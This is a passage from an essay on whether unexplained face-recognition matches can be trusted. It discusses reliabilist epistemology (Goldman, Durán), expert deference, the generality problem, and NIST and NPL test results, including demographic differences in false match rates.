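A defender of the argument could answer that border officers compare strangers all day without being asked for an explanation, so an automatic gate that makes fewer mistakes should not have to meet a higher standard. This is a good reply for border control, and the authorities seem to accept it. European guidelines on passport gates, which Noyes and Hill summarize, allow a gate to accept at most one impostor in a thousand and reject at most 5% of genuine travellers, and require a human operator to monitor it. But holding officers and gates to the same standard leaves open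 what that standard should be. A government that learned that passport officers are no better than students could reasonably decide to ask more of the officers.

### Unfamiliar errors, repeated errors and questions

A person and a network could be equally accurate and equally opaque and still differ in other ways. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that opaque systems are as transparent as people, but objects that what is hidden is different. The hidden processes in people evolved slowly, are much alike from one person to the next, and have familiar results. Networks differ from one another in design, training data and goals, and they change quickly. One worry is that opaque systems may discriminate in new ways that are harder to notice than familiar human prejudice. This is more relevant to face recognition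 than Hill's most dramatic worry, about an AI that destroys humanity while following its instructions.

Zerilli and colleagues suggested that compulsory upgrades and maintenance could do for machines what continuing education does for professionals. This comparison is not very reassuring for face recognition. A doctor who takes a course is still the same doctor, with the same record, but an upgrade may replace the network with one that confuses different pairs of strangers, so the old test results no longer describe the system in use.

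Gillies gives two examples of errors that no person would make. Imperceptibly changing a few pixels in a photograph of an elephant led a network to classify it as a car, and a few sticky notes on a stop sign prevented a self-driving car's network from detecting it. In both cases somebody had altered the input. Ordinary false matches between faces are less bizarre. Noyes and Hill observe that newer algorithms can return several candidates who closely resemble both the person in the photograph and each other. This makes a mistake harder to spot. They also cite research from 2012 in which some images that were difficult for algorithms were easy for people, and vice versa. An officer's feeling that two photographs are easy to compare is therefore a poor guide to whether the software matched them correctly.

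A network's errors also repeat. If two witnesses independently name the same man, the second adds to the evidence, but running the same photograph through the same network again adds nothing, because it repeats the same calculation. If one version of a product tends to confuse a plumber in Leeds with a shoplifter, every shop and police force using that version may make the same mistake about him, whereas some human staff would see the difference. Human errors are not fully independent either. People are generally worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they have had little contact with, so a group of officers may share a weakness. But their abilities vary widely, so a second officer's judgment at least sometimes adds evidence.

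A lawyer can ask a witness how long she has known the defendant, how far away he was, what the light was like, and whether anyone had shown her his photograph beforehand. Her answers help a court decide how much to believe her, even though she cannot explain how she recognised him. An analyst who kept a record of a face-recognition search can answer similar questions about it. A network has no grudge against the defendant and no reason to lie, which counts in its favour, but it cannot volunteer useful details as a witness can, such as that he had a beard when she last saw him.

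### The layperson and the expert

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) argues that both sides of this dispute have chosen the wrong comparison. When ordinary people make important decisions, we expect reasons that others can follow. We do not expect this of experts, because a patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's reasoning in full. Patients still act reasonably when they defer to the doctor.

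Ross takes the conditions for such deference from John Hardwig. Laypeople may defer when they have not done the reasoning themselves, could not do it, and cannot assess the evidence behind it. Ross adapts these conditions to opaque AI:

- Neither people nor transparent programs have done the task on the scale intended for the network.
- No transparent program could practically do it.
- Nobody can satisfactorily explain the network in the time available, and this is a real inability rather than an unwillingness to spend money on it.

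A search through millions of stored faces meets the condition about scale. Comparing one traveller with one passport does not obviously meet it, since officers have always done this, though less well. Nagel mentions an older, transparent method that located 27 landmarks on each face and might need to track 100,000 relationships among them, but was still less accurate than people. The last condition rules out opacity that comes only from a vendor's secrecy. Ross says many existing uses of opaque AI would fail conditions like these.

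Patients rely on medical schools and licensing boards to check their doctor's knowledge rather than testing it themselves, and the boards can revoke a licence. Patients can also ask another doctor, and if most independent experts agree, a layperson does well to accept their view. Deferring to qualified doctors has a long history of turning out better than guessing. Ross holds that trust in experts rests on these arrangements and not on faith in the experts' goodness, so something similar could in principle support trust in a network.

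The closest equivalent to a medical examination is an independent test by an agency such as NIST. But a pass applies only to one version of an algorithm and certain kinds of photograph, and a failure has no effect unless buyers or regulators act on it. Ross lists several bodies that write standards for AI but does not say what a successful certification system would look like.

Ross proposes a substitute for the agreement of colleagues, which is to build several networks with different designs and training data and check whether they reach the same answer. Noyes and Hill provide some support for this. They report that combining the scores of different algorithms improves accuracy, which means the algorithms' errors cannot all be the same. However, Rubab and colleagues found that two separately trained networks had arranged faces in much the same pattern. Two products may therefore agree on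 a wrong match for a shared reason, such as the same flaw in their training photographs. Agreement is most valuable when the developers can show that the training photographs were different.

A track record is the hardest thing to replace. Ross admits that experience with opaque AI is short and "checkered", and tentatively suggests measuring it in epochs, the network's passes through its training data, instead of years. This seems mistaken, because going over the same data again is not experience with new cases, just as rereading a textbook does not give a medical student experience treating patients. Doctors earn a track record because their patients recover or fail to. Police forces often get no such feedback, so a force could use a product for ten years without knowing how often it was right. Noyes and Hill point out that the few reports on police use of face recognition often treat the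 human operator's verdict as the truth, although people make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces.

### Knowing how and giving a rationale

Gillies offers a way to decide when an unexplained ability is enough. He starts from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of knowing how to do something, such as speaking a language or playing chess. For faces, he gives the example of Francesca, a ten-year-old who knows how to recognize her Uncle John. We only have to watch her do it to find out whether she can. Gillies accepts that neural networks have this kind of knowledge, and that if we do not mind people recognizing images without knowing how they do it, we should not mind networks doing the same.

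Gillies contrasts this with knowledge with a rationale, which people can support with explicit reasons and connect to other knowledge. He borrows an example from Leibniz. The peoples known to the ancient world had always seen day turn to night and back within 24 hours, and might have concluded that this happens everywhere. Visitors to Nova Zembla, in the Arctic, later found that it does not. Astronomy explains both the rule and the exception. Like the ancient observations, a network's test record may contain millions of successes without indicating where the network will start to fail.

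Gillies doubts that deep networks can usually provide a rationale for their results, though he allows that methods for explaining them may improve and that their training data can offer clues. His example is Deep Patient, a network that predicted illnesses from medical records but did badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient had been tested did little to help predict the disease. The network seemed to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Such clues are useful, but Gillies thinks they mostly fall short of a full rationale.

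Some decisions need a rationale. A judge must explain a verdict clearly enough for an appeal court to examine the reasons. Gillies considers it obviously unjust to imprison someone without an explicit rationale for their guilt. He makes a similar point about hiring. A company could train a network on its past appointments and have it choose among new applicants, but if a rejected applicant sued for discrimination, the company would have to justify its choice. The network might have learned the prejudices of earlier managers, and without a rationale, people could fail to notice them.

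The distinction still allows unexplained recognition in a courtroom. If Francesca testifies that she saw Uncle John, the judge can rely on her without knowing how she recognized him, provided that the judge explains in the judgment why she is believable and what else supports her testimony. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly holds that we currently want the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) argues that understanding why a decision is correct does more for fairness, trust and the chance to contest it than seeing how the algorithm works inside. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes breaches this duty.

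If the decision-maker has the duty to give reasons, much of the complaint about double standards disappears, because the same duty applies whether the advice came from a colleague or a computer. Forensic examiners already have this duty. Discussing the 2018 comparison on the *Scientific American* podcast episode *Computers Go Head-to-Head with Humans on Face Recognition*, Phillips said that a high score from an algorithm was no reason to "just accept the word of that black box". The presenter, Intagliata, remarked that somebody still has to explain the findings in court. A detective who reports that the software returned a man's photograph, and that the man's bank card was used next door to the shop ten minutes before the theft, gives a judge evidence to examine. The software's accuracy figure is also a reason, but it would be much the same for anyone else whose photograph the software had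 returned.

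## The case for accepting results because the method is reliable

A product's accuracy figure may be a good reason to believe a match, even though it is not specific to any one person. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. This view offers the most direct defence of accepting a match that nobody can explain.

### From Goldman to Durán

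The best-known version of this argument comes from Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman argues that whether a belief is justified depends on how it came about, and he does not assume that the believer can say what justifies it. In one of his examples, Humperdink learns logic from Elmer Fraud, whom he has no reason to trust. Humperdink uses one of Fraud's bogus rules to reach a belief that happens to be guaranteed true, but he is not justified in holding it because he reached it by following that rule. Goldman holds that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Looking at a nearby object in good light is reliable in this sense, unlike guessing or wishful thinking. People need not know how their eyes work to be justified in believing that a door is closed.

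Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to machine learning. For a face match, it amounts to this:

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs.
2. A process can be reliable even if nobody can survey its steps.
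3. People can find out whether a system is reliable from evidence outside its inner workings, such as tests, the knowledge behind its design and independent scrutiny.
4. Evidence of this kind shows that a particular face-recognition system is reliable for comparisons like the one in hand.
5. A user is therefore justified in believing the system's result without an explanation.

Anyone who accepts that people reliably recognize their friends should accept that a process can be reliable even if no one can follow its steps. Most of the objections concern what the evidence of reliability has to show and who has to have that evidence.

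Durán calls a system reliable if it would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that nobody has run yet, so a good record alone does not make it reliable. Durán and Formanek compare such a system to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup and you still have the machine, the next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made the first one by luck.

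Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, apply the theory to forensic examiners, who compare faces and voices for the courts. An examiner needs to be justified in believing the system's estimate of how strongly two photographs support the claim that they show the same person, which is more modest than believing the claim itself.

### Three kinds of reliability indicator

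Durán calls the evidence for a system's reliability "reliability indicators" and sorts them into technical performance, computer-based scientific practice, and the social construction of reliability. He thinks accuracy alone is not enough, and his main example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. But the police had supplied the pictures of criminals, while the others came from the web. The difference may have been in how the photographs were taken or in people's expressions.

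Technical indicators of reliability include how well the test photographs represent the ones in use, how the system performs in extreme cases, and how carefully its developers wrote and checked the software. These indicators would support trusting a face-recognition product if testers had run the current version on photographs with the resolution, lighting and camera angles of those the police submit. The people photographed would also need to be similar in age, sex and ethnicity to the people the police search for, and the testers would have to report error rates at the match threshold the police use. An overall accuracy figure from the vendor, with no description of the photographs, would not be enough.

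Scientific indicators connect the system's task with established knowledge. Durán and colleagues think that face comparison easily meets this standard, because everyone knows that faces can identify people, whereas no accepted theory links faces to criminality. A product would have this support if its developers used research on ageing, pose and lighting to set its conditions of use, and if the vendor claimed no more than a face can show. It would lack this support if the vendor added a feature for spotting dishonest faces.

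This part of the theory is hard to reconcile with reliabilism. Durán writes that Wu and Zhang would not be justified in believing from facial traits that someone is a criminal, however accurate their network was. But if a network kept correctly identifying convicted people in new photographs, all taken in the same way, a strict reliabilist would have to accept beliefs based on its results. The scientific indicators are more useful as a check on the tests. If nothing known about faces could account for a high score, the most likely cause is a flaw in the photographs.

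Social indicators come from debate and scrutiny, especially by people who did not build the system. A face-recognition product has them if independent testers have published their results, certified examiners use it according to written standards, and other forensic scientists have examined its limits. Durán and colleagues expect judges to depend mainly on this kind of evidence, because it is easier to check whether an examiner is certified than to assess a statistical test. In the United States, the Supreme Court's Daubert ruling on scientific evidence already lists peer review, standards and general acceptance alongside testing. The number of police forces that have bought a product should not count, since those forces may all have relied on the vendor's claims.

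Durán has no formula for combining the indicators. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that indicators support trust to different degrees and that others can add to the list. Durán and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to weigh them, and warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which trust rests on the few indicators that happen to be available. A buyer who wanted a product could emphasize whichever indicators favoured it. To prevent this, a police force could decide in advance that no number of certificates makes up for bad results on the relevant photographs.

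### The bird-watchers

People who use machine learning already accept results because the method is reliable, according to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020), a paper by researchers at Google. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert is matching the bird against a vast memory of species. Only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert cannot describe the mental processes behind it. A network trained on millions of photographs of birds is in a similar position to the expert.

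People readily use systems that nobody can explain, such as machine translation, and Smart and colleagues infer from this that users implicitly adopt reliabilism. They think reliability is the only justification available for believing such results, because the technology is so far ahead of the theory. The evidence about users is weak, though. Someone ordering lunch with a translation app may accept its output for that purpose without believing every word, or may have no alternative. Users who do reason from reliability may still have misjudged how reliable the system is. The paper's title refers to a separate argument, that reliability cannot supply the moral justification some decisions need.

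The example also leaves out anyone in the position of an officer with a printed match, who sees only the answer. A third walker who knows nothing about birds and hears both companions name the flycatcher would be in that position. Because their answers are identical, the walker cannot tell whose to believe without finding out which of them is the expert.

### Reliable on which photographs?

The probability of forming a true belief from a model's output equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations, as *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) puts it. The difficulty is to say which set is relevant. Philosophers call this the generality problem, which *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) credits to a 1998 paper by Earl Conee and Feldman. A single match belongs to many classes of cases at once, and the system may have a different accuracy in each. The percentages here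 are invented:

| Description of the process behind one match | Correct results |
|---|---|
| This product, on all the photographs in its tests | 99% |
| This product, on night-time video | 80% |
| This product, on night-time video of men in caps | 60% |
| This product, on this one picture | 0% or 100% |

All four descriptions are true of the same match. A vendor will prefer the description with the 99% figure, and a defence lawyer the one with 60%. The description that covers only one picture is useless because it would make every correct match justified and every wrong one unjustified, so nobody could tell whether a match was justified without already knowing whether it was correct.

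A method's reliability can differ greatly between classes of cases. Smart and colleagues report that dragonflies find water by the way it polarizes light. This works well until they come to a pool of oil, which polarizes light more strongly, and they land in it and get stuck. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but Durán notes that only a fraction of its results in South Korea and Denmark matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. A police product used on night-time video differs from FaceNet used on web photographs in both the system and the pictures, so FaceNet's results give almost no support to a match from the product.

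Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one setting and not in another. To judge reliability in a particular case, a forensic examiner gathers test pairs with the same lighting, pose and resolution as the case photographs, and may also match them for sex and other visible characteristics. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a similar rule for probabilities, which was to use the narrowest class of cases for which there are reliable statistics. Police investigating a night-time robbery by a man in a cap should look for tests on night-time video, and for separate results on men in caps if the tests included enough of them.

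The rule is good enough for most practical purposes, but it does not fully solve the problem. Narrowing the class further leaves fewer test cases, and Durán and colleagues admit that the data will never match a case completely. Examiners also cannot match photographs on a feature they have not thought of. If they overlook one that matters, the estimated strength of the evidence may be too high or too low, and they cannot detect the error from the estimate alone.

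*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) argues that the class also has to include the user, because the process that ends in a belief includes whatever a person does with the output. Suppose a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits looks again. The developer then forms a belief by a more reliable process than the operator does, even though both saw the same label. Similarly, an analyst who knows which pictures to reject may get reliable results from a face-recognition product that misleads an untrained colleague.

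Schmidt and Blatt add that "usually" is too vague a standard, and that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes. They use a well-known example about a driver who has a deposit to make and remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, she can be said to know that the bank will be open, but if missing it would be disastrous, she ought to check. Other philosophers reply that the stakes affect what she should do, not what she knows. On either view, an officer needs better evidence to make an arrest than to make a phone call.

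### Reliable beliefs without reasons

Even a system that is reliable for the right class may leave its user with no reason to believe it. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has the power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. In Keith Lehrer's example, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head without his knowledge. The device gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he never asks where they come from.

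Norman the clairvoyant and Truetemp both form their beliefs through reliable processes, but BonJour denies that Norman's belief is justified and Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, concludes from Norman's case that reliability is not sufficient for justification. The main rival theory, which Feldman and Conee (1985) defend in *Evidentialism*, easily explains why. It holds that the quality of a believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified, and Norman has no evidence.

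An officer who has never seen any test results still has some evidence that Norman lacks. The officer knows that engineers built the software to compare faces and that the police force chose to buy it, and has probably seen it work. This evidence is weak, and none of it concerns dark or blurred pictures. But the officer also has less excuse than Norman, who had no one to ask. Goldman replied to BonJour in 1986 that Norman should have wondered why he had never found any evidence of his clairvoyance, and that being able to reason this way undermines his belief. An officer who could have asked for the test results and didn't is open to the same criticism.

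Computational reliabilists can avoid the problem by requiring reasons. Schmidt and Blatt point out that Durán and Formanek already expect people to give explicit reasons for thinking a system reliable, which makes the theory a hybrid of reliabilism and its rivals. But Durán's 2026 chapter defines a belief as justified if and only if a reliable system generated the output. Taken literally, this would justify the officer who had never heard of the tests, as long as the product happened to be reliable. The hybrid version is more plausible, and much closer to evidentialism than the name "reliabilism" suggests.

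The officer's reasons for trusting a match can come from other people. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most users have to depend on certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognized standards and have their own work scrutinized by other experts. The officer can therefore do without an explanation of the match, but a certifier needs to know a fair amount about how the product works, including the main design choices, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them.

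Trusting a testing body can justify the officer's reliance on the network only if the officer has some reason to think the body does its job well. Otherwise the officer is like Humperdink, who accepts rules from Elmer Fraud without good reason to trust him. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* similarly requires that confidence in a system come from a reliable way of assessing systems. An agency that approved every product would be right about the good ones, but its approval wouldn't help anyone tell them from the bad ones. The approval must also cover the kind of photographs the officer is using.

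Another laboratory can check the testers of a face-recognition network by repeating their count of its mistakes, so trusting the testers does not require an endless series of further checks.

### When the experts are wrong

One objection to social indicators is that whole communities can be mistaken. In the nineteenth century, phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, had their own societies and journals. If acceptance counts as evidence of reliability, there was once some evidence that phrenology was reliable. Durán and colleagues themselves cite phrenology as a discredited ancestor of the idea that criminality shows in the face.

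The best reply is that acceptance counts only when it has survived serious attempts to find fault. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the social indicators as practices that keep a system's reliability open to challenge, audit and correction. Such scrutiny can uncover mistakes that accuracy tests miss. Durán gives the example of a network that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The predictions were accurate, but they reflected the different care that asthmatic patients had received. Doctors who assumed that all patients had received the same care could have drawn a dangerous conclusion.

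If a vendor keeps its training process secret, Durán and colleagues suggest putting more weight on social indicators, with experts having a say in the final decision. But agreement among experts adds little if they haven't seen the evidence. Outside testers can partly make up for the secrecy by running the product on their own photographs. If the vendor forbids that too, the experts' acceptance should carry little weight.

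### Rare errors and errors nobody notices

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity started much of this debate, objected in a 2020 lecture that reliabilists count errors without asking how bad they are. A system that has correctly identified many suspects keeps an excellent record after one egregious mistake, but Humphreys thinks we should stop calling it reliable. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Durán replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) that we should first find out which reliability indicator failed.

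Sometimes a sound indicator stops working because conditions change. Good test results on uncovered faces were no longer a reliable guide when people put on masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Durán would suspend trust in the system until people stop wearing masks or its developers adapt it. In other cases people relied on the wrong indicator, as Wu and Zhang did with accuracy, and should replace it once a better one is available. An indicator may also be missing. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had allowed for this when judging the system reliable. Durán would have the relevant community look for such gaps, as doctors did when they checked Kathryn's medical history.

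He also separates random errors from systematic ones. A serious error that recurs when the system runs again under similar conditions is very unlikely to be bad luck. Rerunning the system can identify a passing computer glitch, but it is little use for false matches. Because the network repeats its calculation, almost every false match will recur, even one between two men who happen to look alike. It would be more informative to compare other photographs of the same two men, or to test other pairs who share the feature that seems to have caused the mistake.

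Durán is right that Humphreys asks for too much, since a standard that rules out a method after a single bad mistake would also rule out most doctors and witnesses. But a serious error can show that users have been judging reliability from the wrong class of cases. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996 because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for the space available. The software had worked on Ariane 4, and the engineers had not adequately checked whether it suited the new rocket's different flight path. The failure looks like a rare exception only if we count the Ariane 4 flights as part of the same record.

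Durán assumes that the relevant community will recognize a serious error, but police may never learn that a match was false. He describes other evidence, above all DNA, as the forensic expert's safety net, and worries about cases that have none. A wrong match is also least likely to be discovered in those cases. If the wrongly matched person has no alibi and the case closes, the police may record another success, and the product's history will look better than it is. A history of successful use is therefore good evidence only where something other than the match established who the person was.

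### What a user needs

An officer can accept a match on the grounds that the method is reliable only if there is test evidence about comparisons like this one. The officer need not have read the evidence, but must have good reason to think that someone has read it and will answer for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* distinguishes reliability from answerability, and an ordinary accuracy record measures only reliability. The record also goes out of date when the vendor updates the software or the shops install new cameras. Smart and colleagues advise checking periodically that a model still fits the population it serves.

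A police force could give this job to a named analyst, who would keep the test reports, know which kinds of photograph they cover, and have the authority to withdraw the product from use. Officers would still have some responsibility. Durán and Jongsma say that doctors should be able to judge whether a system's output is reasonable and whether the input was good, without having to become programmers. For an officer, this means looking at the submitted photograph and, if it is dark, asking the analyst whether the tests included pictures that dark and how often the product was wrong on them. If the analyst doesn't know, the officer can still investigate the name as a lead, but the product's reliability gives no grounds for believing that it has identified the right man.

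## What accuracy tests can and cannot establish

Only a test can show how often a product is wrong on dark pictures, and the same network can get very different scores on different tests. FaceNet scored 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, but accepted only 87.9% of the same-person pairs in Google's held-out photographs at a false match rate of one in a thousand. Schroff and colleagues kept that false match rate and repeated part of the test with images of different sizes:

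| Size of the face image in pixels | Same-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| 65,536 (256 by 256) | 86.4% |
| 25,600 (160 by 160) | 85.7% |
| 14,400 (120 by 120) | 84.5% |
| 6,400 (80 by 80) | 79.5% |
| 1,600 (40 by 40) | 37.8% |

The researchers had trained the network on images of 220 by 220 pixels, and training it on smaller ones might have helped. Heavy compression also worsened its results. When the researchers lowered the JPEG quality setting from 90 to 10, the share fell from 86.5% to 67.3%. In security footage, a face at the back of a shop may well be only 40 pixels wide, and the file may also be heavily compressed.

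The 99.63% figure does not separate false matches from missed matches. FaceNet made 22 mistakes in the test's 6,000 pairs. In 13 of them it rejected a same-person pair, so in the other nine it accepted a pair of strangers. Those nine amount to three in every thousand different-person pairs, three times the rate that Schroff and colleagues allowed on the held-out photographs.

### How many comparisons a test needs

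Even a perfect score on Labeled Faces in the Wild would not have shown that FaceNet was good enough for police searches. Half of the test's pairs, about 3,000, show different people. If the true false match rate is *p* and the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a false match is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 pairs and no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million comparisons without an error, and one in a hundred million would take 300 million.

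Testers can easily generate a large number of test pairs by comparing every photograph with every other. Schroff and colleagues divided their held-out images into five parts and, in each part, compared 100,000 photographs with another 100,000, making ten billion pairs. But these pairs are not independent, because each photograph appears in 100,000 of them. One person whose face the network handles badly can cause many false matches, and a different sample might not include anyone like that.

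Wrong labels, like those on five of the pairs that FaceNet rejected, also limit what a test can measure. Google's researchers tested their networks on about 12,000 photographs from personal collections, whose labels people had checked by hand. But the share of same-person pairs accepted still dropped sharply once the researchers allowed fewer than one false match in 10,000. They attributed the drop to the remaining wrong labels, because at such low rates a single one can noticeably change the result. NIST (2021) had a similar problem in its much larger tests, where some images were profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, or photographs on the wall behind the person. Correcting for these images lowered every algorithm's miss rate.

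### How NIST tests algorithms

NIST tests prototype algorithms that developers submit. For one-to-one matching, it measures the false match and false non-match rates on pairs of photographs. Strangers picked at random often differ in sex or age, which makes them easy to tell apart. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) therefore recommends pairing people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity.

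For one-to-many matching, NIST builds a gallery and runs two sets of searches. Searches for people who are in the gallery give the false negative identification rate. Searches for people who are not in it give the false positive identification rate, the share of such searches that return anyone at or above the threshold. Many algorithms simply compare the submitted photograph with all *N* stored ones, and for them

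false positive identification rate ≈ *N* × false match rate,

as long as the result is small. A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but in a gallery of 100,000 it produces a false positive in about one search in ten. Other algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or search through an index, so the formula does not work for them and NIST advises testing them separately.

NIST also publishes results for searches without a threshold, which are used in investigations where people review a fixed number of the most similar faces. These searches always return somebody, so the false positive identification rate is 100%. The miss rate is close to zero unless the photograph is poor or the person has aged. A vendor can truthfully advertise an excellent hit rate from these searches without mentioning the wrong candidates.

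Leading algorithms do extremely well on NIST's images. In February 2023, an algorithm from the French company Idemia was right 99.88% of the time with 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) listed a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August 2026 that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including a gallery of 12 million people, and in searches that compare visa and border photographs. It said it had cut its identification errors on the visa and border images by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The company published these ranks without the error rates. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation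 of American Scientists, a policy research group, puts errors in NIST's evaluations at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions.

These results leave little doubt that a leading algorithm can find one person among millions when the photographs are good. A buyer still has to check which kind of photograph was used in each test. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported that in January 2026 a single Entrust algorithm ranked 131st on one-to-one comparisons of border and kiosk photographs and 181st when the face was turned at least 45 degrees from the camera.

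### Differences by sex, age and origin

In 2019, NIST published its first large study of demographic differences and found that most algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. The differences were much larger for false positives than for false negatives. In searches of 1.6 million American mugshots, African American women had higher rates of false positives, which could lead to false accusations. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, added that not every algorithm produced these higher rates, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

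The two kinds of error have different causes, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains. Misses depend heavily on photography. They are more common when a camera underexposes dark skin, overexposes fair skin, or hasn't been adjusted for very tall or short people. False matches between people of the same group occur even in high-quality portraits, possibly because the developer trained the network on too few faces from that group. A police force can therefore reduce misses by improving its cameras, but it cannot count on this to remove differences in false match rates between groups.

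NIST's December 2025 update shows how much false match rates can still differ between demographic groups. In one example, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics was set to a threshold meant to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. The actual rate was about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. All of the photographs were well-lit frontal portraits.

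NIST's one-to-many test used a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions and more than 850,000 search photographs. One algorithm's false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another's was never more than three times as high. Some of the 200-fold difference came from the gallery, which contained more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so created more chances for false matches among them.

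Most of a face-recognition system's errors can affect a small group. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a gallery holds 80,000 men and 20,000 women. The false match rate is one in ten million between men and one in 100,000 between women, and the algorithm never confuses a man with a woman. Searches for men who are not in the gallery then produce a false positive 0.8% of the time, and searches for women about 20% of the time. An operator who had set the threshold using tests on men would get far more false positives than expected. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, which causes more misses in every other group.

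Across the algorithms it has tested, NIST finds more false positives for African and Asian faces, women, the old and the very young, with exceptions. It uses country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity and does not measure skin colour directly. The Federation of American Scientists cautions that nobody yet knows how much of the difference is due to skin tone and how much to facial structure. Results for people born in Nigeria may therefore be a poor guide to error rates for Black people in Detroit or London.

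### Tests of British police systems

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tests products that British police use or might buy. It recruited 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras but including some police cadets, and mixed their photographs in with about 180,000 real custody images with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. The laboratory first tested NEC's software for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). At lower thresholds, the live version of the software produced more false positives, and more for Black people than for Asian or white people, as Computer Weekly reported.

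The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, the main national store of police photographs. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. NPL then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the gallery:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
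|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more people in every hundred, but nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database then returns somebody else, compared with 2.7% across all groups. Each group's share of the false matches also depends on whom the police search for. When NPL gave every group equal weight at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates and white men 4%. When searches were weighted by actual arrests, most of which are of white men, the shares were 9% and 29%. So an individual Black woman's risk of a false match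 can be high even if few of the people wrongly returned are Black women.

*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports NPL's most recent test, of software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. In the summer of 2022, volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff 3,988 times, and NPL later ran the recordings through the software. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognized the volunteers on 89% of passes. It raised seven false alerts when their photographs were removed from a watchlist of about 180,000 images. NPL estimates that a more realistic watchlist of 18,000 would produce about one false alert per 5,700 people passing, and a list of 1,800 about one per 57,000.

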